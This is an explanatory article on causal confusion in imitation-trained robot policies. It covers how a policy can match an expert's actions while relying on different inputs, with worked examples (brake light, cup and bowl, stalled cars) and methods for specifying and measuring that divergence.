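# How to compare what an imitation-trained robot relies on with what its expert relies on

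## Why a robot can copy an expert's actions while relying on different inputs

Imitation learning trains a robot from recorded examples of a task. The expert is the person or program that performs the task, usually someone who steers the robot arm by remote control or guides it through the motions by hand. The robot records its camera and joint-sensor readings and the expert's action at each moment. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a policy, the function that turns the robot's inputs into actions. The simplest such algorithm is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. It feeds a recorded input to a neural network, compares the output with the action the expert took at that moment, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

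Some policies take in a handful of numbers, but vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are very large networks, take in far more. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a function that takes the current images from several cameras, the robot's own state (its joint angles and how far its gripper is open) and an instruction in words, and returns an action. Most of this input has no bearing on what the expert does next. Someone reaching for a cup looks at the cup, while the camera also records the bowl beside it, the colour of the counter and the light from the window.

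Behaviour cloning scores a policy by comparing its actions with the expert's. The demonstrations don't record which inputs the expert used, so the score cannot measure whether the policy uses the same ones. An agent's reliance on an input is how much its action changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. A nuisance input is one that does not influence the expert's action, though it may correlate with that action in the demonstrations. A policy can rely heavily on a nuisance input and still match the expert on every recorded example. It goes wrong under distribution shift, when the situations it meets in use differ from those in its training data. This may happen because somebody has moved a bowl, or because the policy's own small errors have carried the robot to a position that the expert never visited.

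### The brake light and the experiments of 2019

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same human demonstrations. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a small indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models fit the demonstrations well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the indicator is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings. When A is driving, however, the indicator stays off until A brakes, so A does not start braking when a pedestrian is ahead.

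De Haan and colleagues called this causal misidentification, though it is now commonly called causal confusion. The cloned policy mistakes a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for its cause. Driving and manipulation are especially prone to it because the effects of actions appear in the camera images. The expert's last action affects the current image and also tends to resemble the next action, so traces of the last action correlate with the next one even where they have no influence on it.

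The paper that describes the hypothetical brake light also reports experiments with the same pattern. The tasks were MountainCar (a toy problem of driving a car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In the "confounded" condition, the policy also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no added digit. Both conditions used the same network designs and demonstrations.

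All the policies reached near-zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the researchers let them act, the original policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded ones either needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. As a way to choose between policies, validation loss was most misleading in Pong, where the confounded policy had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but played worse. Correlations would not have identified the nuisance input either. In MountainCar, it shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, which falls between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits shared by the two true causes.

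The researchers planted the nuisance input themselves, as they acknowledged. Because a sceptic could object to this, they also reproduced a result from a driving project that had not set out to plant one. In that project, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. The policies received a view of the road ahead and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one variant, the map also showed the car's own recent path. Each policy then drove ten times in each of eight places that were not used in its training, and the game's autopilot took over whenever the car sat still for 30 seconds.

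| Policy | Validation "perplexity" (lower is better) | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The first column is a cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history gave the expert's action a typical probability of about 43%, against 37% for the policy without. It predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far between interventions. The same reversal appeared when the map pointed north instead of in the direction of travel, where history cut the distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70. The intervention rates and distances don't match exactly, since 1.30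 interventions per 100 m would put about 77 m between them. Presumably the averages over runs were calculated differently, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than conversion between columns.

The table is strong evidence for the symptom of causal confusion, where more information gives better prediction but worse driving. It does not show directly that the policy was steering by the drawn path, because nobody altered the path while holding the rest of the picture fixed. De Haan and colleagues took the table as strong evidence of causal confusion outside the laboratory, but Wang and colleagues themselves attributed the result to overfitting to the expert's data distribution.

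### The cup and the bowl

A smaller case, simple enough to work through by hand, shows how a robot can copy an expert's actions but rely on different inputs. It follows a scenario in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching robot arms by demonstration. A person teaches an arm to pick up a cup, and a bowl happens to stand beside the cup in every demonstration.

Suppose x1 is the cup's position and x2 is the bowl's, both in centimetres along the same line and each measured from its own average over the demonstrations. Because the bowl always keeps the same distance from the cup, x1 and x2 are always equal. The expert reaches to the cup, so the expert's action is x1. The policy is a weighted sum, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training finds the weights.

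In the demonstrations x2 = x1, so the policy's output is (w1 + w2)·x1 and its average squared error is (w1 + w2 − 1)² times the average of x1². That error is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. The following policies therefore all fit the demonstrations perfectly, but their outputs differ when the bowl is moved 10 cm away from the cup.

| w1 (cup) | w2 (bowl) | Error on the demonstrations | Gripper's miss when only the bowl moves 10 cm |
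|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 cm, in the direction of the bowl's move |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 cm, in the direction of the bowl's move |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 cm, in the opposite direction |

Training usually sets the weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to it. Here the two slopes are identical at every step, so if both weights start at zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each, when their sum reaches 1. The expert's reliance is 1 on the cup and 0 on the bowl, but the policy's is 0.5 on each, and its gripper closes 5 cm from where it should.

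The even split also depends on the units in which the data is recorded. Suppose the software records the bowl's position in half-centimetres, so that its number is always twice the cup's. The slope for w2 is now twice the slope for w1, and gradient descent from zero stops at w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.4. If the bowl moves 10 cm, which is 20 half-centimetres, the gripper misses by 8 cm. The expert did nothing differently, but the bowl's position, a nuisance input, got more weight because it was recorded in larger numbers.

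Dai and colleagues give the general version for any linear policy. The recorded inputs form a matrix M with one row per moment, and the expert's actions form a matrix U, so that U = M·W*, where W* holds the expert's true weights. If some weighted combination of the input columns always cancels out, there are infinitely many non-zero matrices V with M·V = 0, whose columns lie in the null space of M. Then M·(W* + V) = M·W* = U, so W* + V fits the demonstrations exactly as well as W* does. At test time the inputs form a new matrix, M_test, and the policy's actions differ from the expert's by M_test·V, which is zero if the old correlation still holds and non-zero if it has broken. In the example, W* is (1, 0), the learned weights are (0.5, 0.5), and V is their difference, (−0.5, 0.5). For a cup at 0 and a bowl at 10, the error is −0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10, which is 5 cm again.

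The paper attributes the null space to any non-zero correlation between inputs, but strictly it requires an exact linear dependence. A real bowl's distance from the cup varies, and any variation makes the best-fitting weights unique. This is of limited help in practice. If the distance has a standard deviation of half a centimetre, a policy that puts half its weight on the bowl has a typical error of 2.5 mm on the demonstrations, which a human demonstrator's own imprecision could easily hide. Deep networks are not linear, but they can agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere in far more ways than a two-weight policy can.

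The same thing happens on real robots. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), an arm had to pull a target book from a shelf. It had to pull horizontally if nothing was stacked on the target, and vertically if another book was, because a horizontal pull would bring the top book down.

The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but each motion occurred more often in front of one background colour. When the researchers tested the policy in front of the white background, which had appeared more often with horizontal pulls, it succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally with a book still on top. After they rebalanced the demonstrations, it succeeded 84% of the time.

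Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental features that robot policies may rely on, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness in pretrained VLAs as unresolved.

### Stopped cars and copied actions

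The bowl stays in place whatever the gripper does, but other nuisance correlations depend on the robot's own behaviour, and these can cause a policy to keep repeating a mistake.

The inertia problem is the best-known example from driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator on camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the demonstrations, a car that is stopped, for instance at a red light, almost always remains stopped a moment later. The policy learns to associate low speed with no throttle. Once the car stops, the policy can keep it stopped because its speed is zero, even after the light turns green.

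The team counted the test drives that failed because the car had not used the throttle for at least the last eight seconds. Their share rose as training data grew from 2 hours of driving towards 100, because more ordinary driving also includes more time standing still. Removing the speed input would not solve the problem, since the policy needs it to determine when to accelerate or brake. The team instead trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still failed to start.

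In the closely related copycat problem, the policy repeats the expert's last action instead of working out the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a traffic light. The expert brakes for many time steps, then accelerates for many more after the light changes. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only at the step where the expert switches, so it would score 99% over 100 steps. But when the policy drives the car itself, it never sets off, because the previous action is now its own, which was to brake.

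Wen and colleagues argue that two conditions produce the copycat problem: the expert's actions correlate strongly over time, and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs, often from just two consecutive camera frames. They cloned experts in six simulated control tasks, giving each policy the last two observations, and measured how well a small separate network could predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than their experts in all six tasks. In Hopper, the squared error fell from 0.00860 for the expert to 0.00107 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, never started moving. Wen and colleagues also point out that the 2019 experiments were all copycat cases, since the nuisance input was always the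 previous action, so those experiments provide little evidence about reliance on bowls or backgrounds.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute that causality is the right diagnosis. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), they attribute these failures to covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs) driven by feedback from the policy's own actions.

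Part of the argument depends on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain this with a lawn sprinkler in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*. If you observe that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, you learn something about the season, and therefore about the chance of rain and the state of the pavement. You learn nothing about the season if you turn the sprinkler on yourself. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. Two variables are confounded when observing the first and setting it lead to different predictions about the second.

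Spencer and colleagues say that they could find no true confounder in the 2019 set-ups, because the policy observes every relevant variable. Behaviour cloning would then recover the expert if it had unlimited data covering all situations. They think it fails because data are finite or the network cannot represent the expert exactly. Some error therefore remains, and the policy comes to rely on features that predict well but feed its own mistakes back to it. They quote a known bound: if a policy errs with probability ε at each step, the number of wrong steps over T steps can grow as T²ε, whereas a learner that can ask the expert about the states it actually reaches can keep it to Tε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the worst case is 10 wrong steps without the expert's help and 0.1 with it.

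In the paper's experiments with 25 expert trajectories, plain behaviour cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3258 on Hopper against 3554. Both differences were within the spread of the runs. These are the ordinary versions of the tasks, on which the 2019 policies without the extra input also tended towards the expert's level. But the paper also reports that cloning did reasonably well when earlier experiments with weak results, including those of de Haan and colleagues, were repeated with stronger optimisation and different networks. If so, the size of the 2019 effect depends partly on how well the policies were trained.

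The two sides disagree less about confounding than they seem to. Spencer and colleagues are right about all the inputs taken together, because if someone puts the cup and the bowl in given places, the expert acts just as if they had happened to be there. The difference returns when the inputs are considered one at a time. In the demonstrations, seeing the bowl at 10 cm means that the expert will reach to 10 cm, but moving the bowl there by hand doesn't change where the expert reaches. Their guarantee also depends on data that cover all situations, and the cup-and-bowl data do not, because the two are never apart. A thousand more demonstrations of the same sort would leave the weights at 0.5 and 0.5, whereas in this linear case one noise-free demonstration with the bowl out of place would be enough to fix them at 1 and 0. The example also has no feedback, so feedback cannot be the full explanation.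 Spencer and colleagues concede that if the expert acts on something the policy cannot observe, a causal problem remains even with infinite data.

Recent work on manipulation supports the emphasis on coverage, at least when the problem comes from the policy's use of history. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on tasks that require memory, one of which was to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed between attempts. In one experiment, the network was forced to encode the number of buttons pressed so far, which it needed for the task. This improved the network's estimate of that number on unseen expert recordings. On the policy's own attempts, however, it cut the accuracy of the estimate from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The paper's explanation is that expert recordings cover only a small fraction of the possible histories,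 so the network estimates the number from cues that are reliable only in those recordings. This could equally be called causal confusion in how the network estimates the number, rather than in how it chooses actions.

The damage also depended on design. It was much smaller for policies that predicted 50 future actions at a time than for policies that predicted 10. From expert recordings to the policies' own attempts, the error in reading off the state of the task grew 2.9-fold for the 50-action policies and 7.2-fold for the 10-action policies. So "history hurts" is too crude a rule, though a large gap remained between these policies and one with direct access to the true state.

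The diagnosis does affect the remedy. De Haan and colleagues used interventions to search for the true causes of the expert's actions, while Spencer and colleagues proposed using a simulator to measure the shift and correct for it. More data does not necessarily mean better coverage, as the stalled cars show, and Guo and colleagues describe a robot set-up in which the shortcut solves the training problem exactly and no amount of data removes it. They group the inertia problem, the copycat problem and the VLA failures together and regard them as unsolved under either diagnosis. The test for a particular case is the same under both, which is to move the bowl but not the cup and see whether the gripper follows the bowl.

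## Defining a divergence before measuring it

The verdict from a test that moves the bowl depends on how far the bowl moves, which scenes the test starts from and how large a response counts as a fault. Two assessors who choose these differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same robot, so a divergence has to be defined before it is measured.

### Reliance as a number

Give an agent, either the expert or the policy, an input X. Its response is a distribution over actions, π(X), since a person or a network may act slightly differently each time. Then replace one part of the input, leave the rest as it was, and call the altered input X′. The agent's reliance on that part is

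reliance = E[ D( π(X), π(X′) ) ]

where D is a distance between the two distributions and E is the average over a stated range of situations.

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a definition of this form for VLAs, the Interventional Significance Score. They replace a patch of the image with an average patch from the training data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A 5 cm shift scores 12.5 if the spread is 1 cm, but 0.5 if the spread is 5 cm.

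That works for ranking the parts of an image within one policy, but it is awkward for comparing a person with a network. Their spreads differ, and any shift scores infinity for an agent that never varies its action. The distance in centimetres between the average actions avoids both problems, but it can miss a change in behaviour. An agent that switches from always going straight to going left and right equally often keeps the same average action.

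Zhang and colleagues apply their definition only to the policy, but a comparison needs the same quantity for the expert, and the formula does not require a network. The replacement must therefore work for both the policy and the expert. Moving a bowl 10 cm to the left works for both, whereas an average patch can be fed to a network but cannot be put on a table in front of a person.

The expert reaches for the cup, while the cloned policy split its weight equally between the cup and the bowl.

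| What moves by d | Change in the expert's action | Change in the policy's action | Policy minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl only | 0 | 0.5d | +0.5d (over-reliance) |
| Cup only | d | 0.5d | −0.5d (under-reliance) |
| Both together | d | d | 0 |

The policy relies too much on the bowl and too little on the cup, and an assessment has to show both. If it showed only the first, an engineer might hide the bowl from the policy by fixing that input at its average value of zero. The policy would then output half the cup's position, so for a cup 10 cm from its average place, the gripper would stop 5 cm short.

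The direction of the response matters too. The policy with weights 1.5 and −0.5 also shifts by half the bowl's movement, but in the opposite direction, and it over-relies on the cup as well. An agent could match the expert's reliance on the cup while moving away from it. Equal reliance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for two agents to use an input in the same way.

The robot that pulled books from a shelf probably had both faults, since it followed the white background and neglected the book stacked on its target. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that *Demo-SCORE*, a method that trains classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The failures did occur when a book was on top, but the policy had neglected that cue.

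### Correlated, informative, or used

"Irrelevant" has several meanings in statistics. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines them separately and shows when they conflict. The table applies five of these meanings to the cup, the bowl and the evenly weighted policy.

| Meaning of "irrelevant" | True of the cup? | True of the bowl? |
|---|---|---|
| Its position is statistically independent of the expert's action in the demonstrations | No | No |
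| It adds no information about that action to someone who knows the other object's position | Yes | Yes |
| The best policy without it predicts the expert equally well | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it never changes the policy's output | No | No |
| Setting it by hand does not change the expert's action | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the cup from the bowl, and nobody can fill it in from the demonstrations, because that requires a scene in which one changes without the other. The fourth row describes the policy's reliance and the fifth describes the expert's. The over-reliance is the difference between these two rows on the bowl.

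More refined statistics on the demonstrations do not help, as de Haan and colleagues found in MountainCar. They measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two true causes gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the nuisance input gave 0.027. A standard causal-discovery algorithm would have classified none of the three as a cause, because the simulated car's previous state and action determine its current state exactly, so the current state adds almost no information. Much of what a robot sees is predictable in the same way.

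The choice of replacement value can also reintroduce correlation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) tabulates more than two dozen methods that explain a model by removing inputs and replacing them with zeros, default values, blurred versions or values from the data. Methods that use values from the data can draw them from the whole data set or only from examples that match the remaining inputs.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for drawing unknown inputs from the whole data set, rather than only from cases that match the known inputs. In their example, a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data the two are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. They score each input by its Shapley value, which is how much revealing that input changes the expected output, averaged over every order of revealing the inputs. Suppose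 both inputs are 1. The expected output is 0.5 before either is known. If x2 is revealed first and the method draws x1 to match it, the expected output rises to 1 and x2 gets 0.5 of credit. If x2 is revealed second, it gets none. Its average is therefore 0.25, even though the model does not use it. If the method draws x1 from the whole data set instead, x2 scores zero.

For the bowl, matching causes the opposite error. The only bowl position that matches the cup is the one it already had, so even a policy that followed the bowl alone would show no reliance on it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also favours unmatched draws when the aim is to explain the model itself. In its loan example, the inputs ranked highest using unmatched draws affected the predicted risk of default far more than those ranked highest using matched draws. However, unmatched draws can produce impossible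 scenes, such as a bowl occupying the same space as the cup, which the assessor has to exclude.

Finally, a network can contain information that has no effect on its actions. For example, one layer might compute the positions of both objects, and the next might give the bowl's position a weight of 0 and the other object's a weight of 1. A researcher could read the bowl's position perfectly from the first layer, yet moving the bowl would not shift the gripper. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to studies that look for information in the hidden layers of VLAs.

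### The Markov blanket and the three regions

The Markov blanket of an action is the smallest set of inputs such that, once those are known, the other inputs give no further information about the action. If the bowl sometimes moves independently of the cup, the Markov blanket of the expert's action is the cup's position. In the original demonstrations, the bowl's position predicts the action equally well, so there are two Markov blankets and no statistical reason to prefer either.

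Zhang and colleagues use the idea to divide an image into three regions. The robot region contains the arm and gripper. The task-support region contains the objects involved in the task and the surfaces or racks it needs. The nuisance region contains everything that does not physically interact with the task, such as wall colour, reflections and distractor objects. They state as a proposition that the robot and task-support regions together are the Markov blanket of the expert's action.

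They stipulate this about what they call an "ideal" expert. They replayed each recorded episode in a simulator, which labelled the regions frame by frame. They never tested whether the expert acted differently when a wall or a reflection was changed.

A real expert could depart from the split in either direction. Someone who steers an arm through a camera feed might judge the gripper's height from its shadow, which belongs to the nuisance region. The bowl is a distractor unless it is in the way, in which case any competent expert reaches around it. A scripted expert that reads coordinates from the simulator relies on no pixels. The union of the two regions is also unlikely to be the smallest sufficient set, since few people need to see the whole table to pick up a cup.

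The split is still useful because it takes little effort to apply to thousands of frames, more than a human expert would be willing to review. But it assumes what the expert relies on, and anyone who uses it in an assessment should state that. It also directs attention to over-reliance. For example, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which Zhang and colleagues compute from the split, would give a perfect score to a policy that responded only to its own arm and ignored the cup.

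### Stages, redundant cues and unequal sensors

A person putting a cup on a shelf needs to know where the cup is until they grasp it, and then where the shelf is. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reports that robot policies also vary in this way. On the simulated manipulation tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, it found that the contribution of each kind of input depended on the phase of the task.

An average over the whole task can hide a brief but large reliance. If moving the bowl shifts the action by 5 cm during 10 steps out of 100 and has no effect during the rest, the average shift is 0.5 cm. A constant shift of 0.5 cm gives the same average and may be harmless. Reliance should therefore be measured separately for each stage of the task. Events such as the gripper closing are better stage boundaries than clock time, because the policy may be slower than the expert.

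Another difficulty is that the expert and the policy can rely on different cues and still behave the same when those cues always occur together. Suppose every cup has a red band painted round it, and the expert finds the cup by its outline while the policy finds it by the band. Both reach the right place as long as every cup has its band, so the difference matters only if the robot will ever meet a plain cup.

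Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much reliance on an input can vary among models that predict about equally well. They scramble one input across the data and divide the model's new error by its old one, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. They then consider every model of a chosen type that predicts nearly as well as a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. A wide range means that accuracy does not settle which input a policy uses, as with the cup and the bowl, so each policy needs its own test. If even the lowest value is high, every accurate policy of that type relies on the input. Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, so for a VLA their method is more useful for framing the question than for calculating an answer.

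A test that changes one input at a time can also miss reliance on redundant inputs. If two cameras show the cup and the policy can work from either, covering either one alone changes nothing, so the test detects no reliance on either. The assessor also has to cover both at once.

The robot may also have sensors that the expert lacks, such as a camera on the wrist. The expert's reliance on that camera is zero, but not all of the policy's use of it should count as over-reliance, since the camera shows the cup that the expert sees by eye. The comparison should measure reliance on things in the world, such as the cup and the light, rather than on particular sensors. An extra sensor becomes a problem when it also responds to something that has no bearing on the expert's action.

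Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built such a case in simulation. An ant-like robot walks through a maze in the wind. The expert uses the true orientation of the robot's body, but the policy instead gets a compass reading that the wind disturbs. When the wind pattern differed from the one in the demonstrations, a policy trained by behaviour cloning on all the available inputs never reached the goal of the medium-sized maze, while the expert succeeded in 87.6% of runs. A policy that left out the compass and used a short history of the other inputs succeeded in 77.9%.

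Testing under the original wind would not have exposed the fault. With three other learning methods, policies that used the compass did about as well in those conditions as policies that didn't, and sometimes appeared better. The size of the effect varied with the disturbance. For a simulated humanoid with a vibration sensor that picked up earth tremors, cloning succeeded in 5.4% of runs with the sensor and 10.4% without it. Tagor and colleagues also needed a causal diagram of the task to know which sensor to leave out, and someone assessing a real robot may not have one.

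### What the expert knew and the robot cannot see

The ant robot also lacked a fact that its expert had, its true orientation. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem using the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where none is visible. A self-driving car that learns from them has no forecast, so its reliance on the forecast is zero however it is trained. It can try to infer the hidden fact from the journey so far, but it risks counting its own behaviour as evidence too, and concluding from its high speed that there is no ice.

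Their simplest case, taken from earlier work, has five levers. One special lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is special, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The robot does not know, so it starts at random, pulls lever 1 and wins nothing.

The correct inference uses only the outcome of the pull. The special lever fails a quarter of the time and an ordinary one three quarters of the time, so after a failed pull of lever 1, the chance that it is special falls from 20% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, or about 8%. A policy cloned from the expert's histories also treats the pull itself as evidence, because in the demonstrations the expert was six times as likely to pull lever 1 when it was special. In effect, the policy calculates the chance as (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3, so the failed pull raises it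 from 20% to 33%. The policy then pulls lever 1 again with a probability of 27%, when that probability should have dropped to 14%.

Vuorio and colleagues call the cloned version the conditional policy and the corrected version the interventional policy. The interventional policy treats the robot's past actions as its own choices, not as clues to what the expert knew. The conditional policy's failure resembles the copycat problem, but more demonstrations do not fix it. The failure is worst when the expert acts consistently and outcomes are noisy, because the actions then provide most of the evidence about what the expert knew.

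The proposed remedy first has the robot act using a policy that has no access to the hidden fact. Its actions then reveal nothing about that fact, so a network trained to infer it from these runs has to use the outcomes. The researchers use this network to estimate the hidden fact in each of the expert's recordings, then train the robot to imitate the expert given that estimate. In use, the robot alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it.

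With the levers, this method came close to the correct interventional policy. Vuorio and colleagues also tested it on three simulated control tasks. Only the expert knew which key fired which engine of a lunar lander, how fast a running robot was supposed to go, or what goal a walking robot had to reach. The method clearly beat plain cloning in all three tasks. In two it matched DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and in the third it came close.

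These conditions were favourable because the demonstrations were unlimited, the robot could practise in the environment, and the hidden fact stayed constant throughout each run. A forecast might meet that last condition, but patches of ice along a road would not. The proof that recordings alone can be enough requires each recording to include every combination of state and action infinitely often. The method also doesn't help in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

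*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden facts that the expert saw from noise that nobody saw but that altered the recorded actions. In its example of airline pricing, the experts know the seasonal patterns, but fluctuating operating costs also change the prices without the experts' knowledge. A policy should imitate the response to the season and not the noise. As the best available target, Shao and colleagues propose the expert's intended action, averaged over whatever hidden facts are consistent with the history. This is a sensible standard for an assessor too, but when there is no noise, it is the same as the conditional policy. It then has the same fault with the levers, unless the average excludes the robot's own actions as evidence.

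If a robot doesn't rely on a fact it cannot observe, the assessment should report this as a limit of its sensors. But if the robot uses its own past actions as a substitute for that fact, that is a fault in the policy.

### The specification

The assessor should settle four things in writing before any test. The first is how to group the inputs, and it should be possible to change each group without changing the others. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, their search for the expert's true causes worked less well. The final reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by running policies, and from −140 to −165 when they searched by asking the expert. Lighting is often a problem on real robots, because it changes the pixels of the cup along with everything else.

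| Item | What to state | Entry for the cup and bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Input groups | What to change separately, and what to change together | Cup; bowl; both |
| Replacement values | Changes that are physically possible and identical for expert and policy | Move the object up to 10 cm along the counter, without contact |
| Range of situations | Scenes and stages covered, and anything the expert knew that the robot cannot observe | Any cup position within reach, until the fingers close; nothing hidden |
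| Size of difference that matters | A threshold in units of action, from the tolerance of the task | 1 cm, because the open gripper is 2 cm wider than the cup |

The evenly weighted policy fails on these entries because moving either object alone by 10 cm puts the policy's action 5 cm from the expert's, five times the threshold. If the cup and bowl stood on a tray that kept them within 1 cm of their usual spacing, the policy's action would be at most 0.5 cm from the expert's, and the policy would pass.

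## Finding out what the expert relies on

In the cup-and-bowl example, we set the expert's reliance at 1 on the cup and 0 on the bowl, but with a real expert, somebody has to measure it. The most direct way is to set an input by hand and watch what the expert does. De Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake indicator on and off while a person drives would not change the person's braking, which would show that the light does not cause the braking. Few experts have time for a test of every input, so researchers also use substitutes. The table ranks the options roughly from strongest to weakest.

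| Evidence | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Change an input and record the expert's action | Expert time for every question | The expert behaves in the test as in ordinary work |
| Randomise the starting scene and see what varies with the expert's actions | Many fresh demonstrations | The expert uses only information about the true state of the task |
| Ask the expert to point out what matters | A little extra time per session | The expert knows and remembers every cue |
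| Track the expert's eyes | An eye tracker, with calibration | Looking at something means using it |
| Have an analyst or a model label the recordings | Almost no expert time | The labeller's idea of the task matches the expert's |

Gaze is arguably better evidence than the expert's own account, because people have less control over where they look than over what they say. But gaze shows only where the expert is looking, while the expert can explain that a light's colour matters and its position doesn't.

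### Asking the expert about chosen situations

Each input either influences the expert or does not, so with n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs that the expert relies on. De Haan and colleagues represent each set as a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs the policy may see. Their search for the right mask has five steps.

1. Train one network on the demonstrations under all the masks. For each training example, draw a mask at random, set the hidden inputs to zero, and give the network both the remaining inputs and the mask itself. The mask lets the network distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero.
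2. Let the network act under randomly drawn masks, and save the situations it reaches.
3. In each situation, measure how far the actions under the different masks disagree, using the average KL divergence from their mixture. Keep the situations with the most disagreement.
4. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
5. Score a series of masks by how well the policy under each one matches the expert's answers. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each input adds to the score, use it to concentrate on promising masks, and return the best one.

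The regression keeps the search manageable. Thirty inputs have more than a billion masks, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

The cup and the bowl have just four possible masks. Suppose the cup is at 10 cm, the bowl is at 0 cm, and the expert's answer is to reach to 10 cm.

| Inputs the policy may see | Policy's reach | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 10 cm | 0 |
| Cup and bowl | 5 cm | 25 |
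| Bowl only | 0 cm | 100 |
| Neither | 0 cm | 100 |

Letting the policy see the cup lowers the average error from 100 to 12.5, and letting it see the bowl raises the average error from 50 to 62.5. So after one answer from the expert, the regression keeps the cup and excludes the bowl.

The second step works only if the network reaches a situation in which the cup and bowl are apart. In the 2019 experiments, the nuisance input was the previous action, which changes as soon as the policy acts differently from the expert. But a robot arm that reaches for a cup does not normally move the bowl. Somebody has to move the bowl first, because if the two objects always stay together, the three masks that include at least one of them will agree in every situation, and the search will find no useful questions.

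A second version of the search doesn't use the expert's answers. It runs the policy under one mask at a time and scores each run by its total reward. Both versions identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. In one MountainCar comparison, the first version used 20 expert answers and the second used 30 runs, while DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to reach similar rewards. In Hopper, DAgger needed tens of thousands.

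The Atari games provide only pixels, not a ready-made list of inputs. The researchers therefore trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and whose training encourages each number to capture a separate aspect of the scene. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by reward did as well as a policy that worked from similarly compressed images without the added digit. To check the Pong mask, they replaced the numbers it excluded with random values and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the digit changed.

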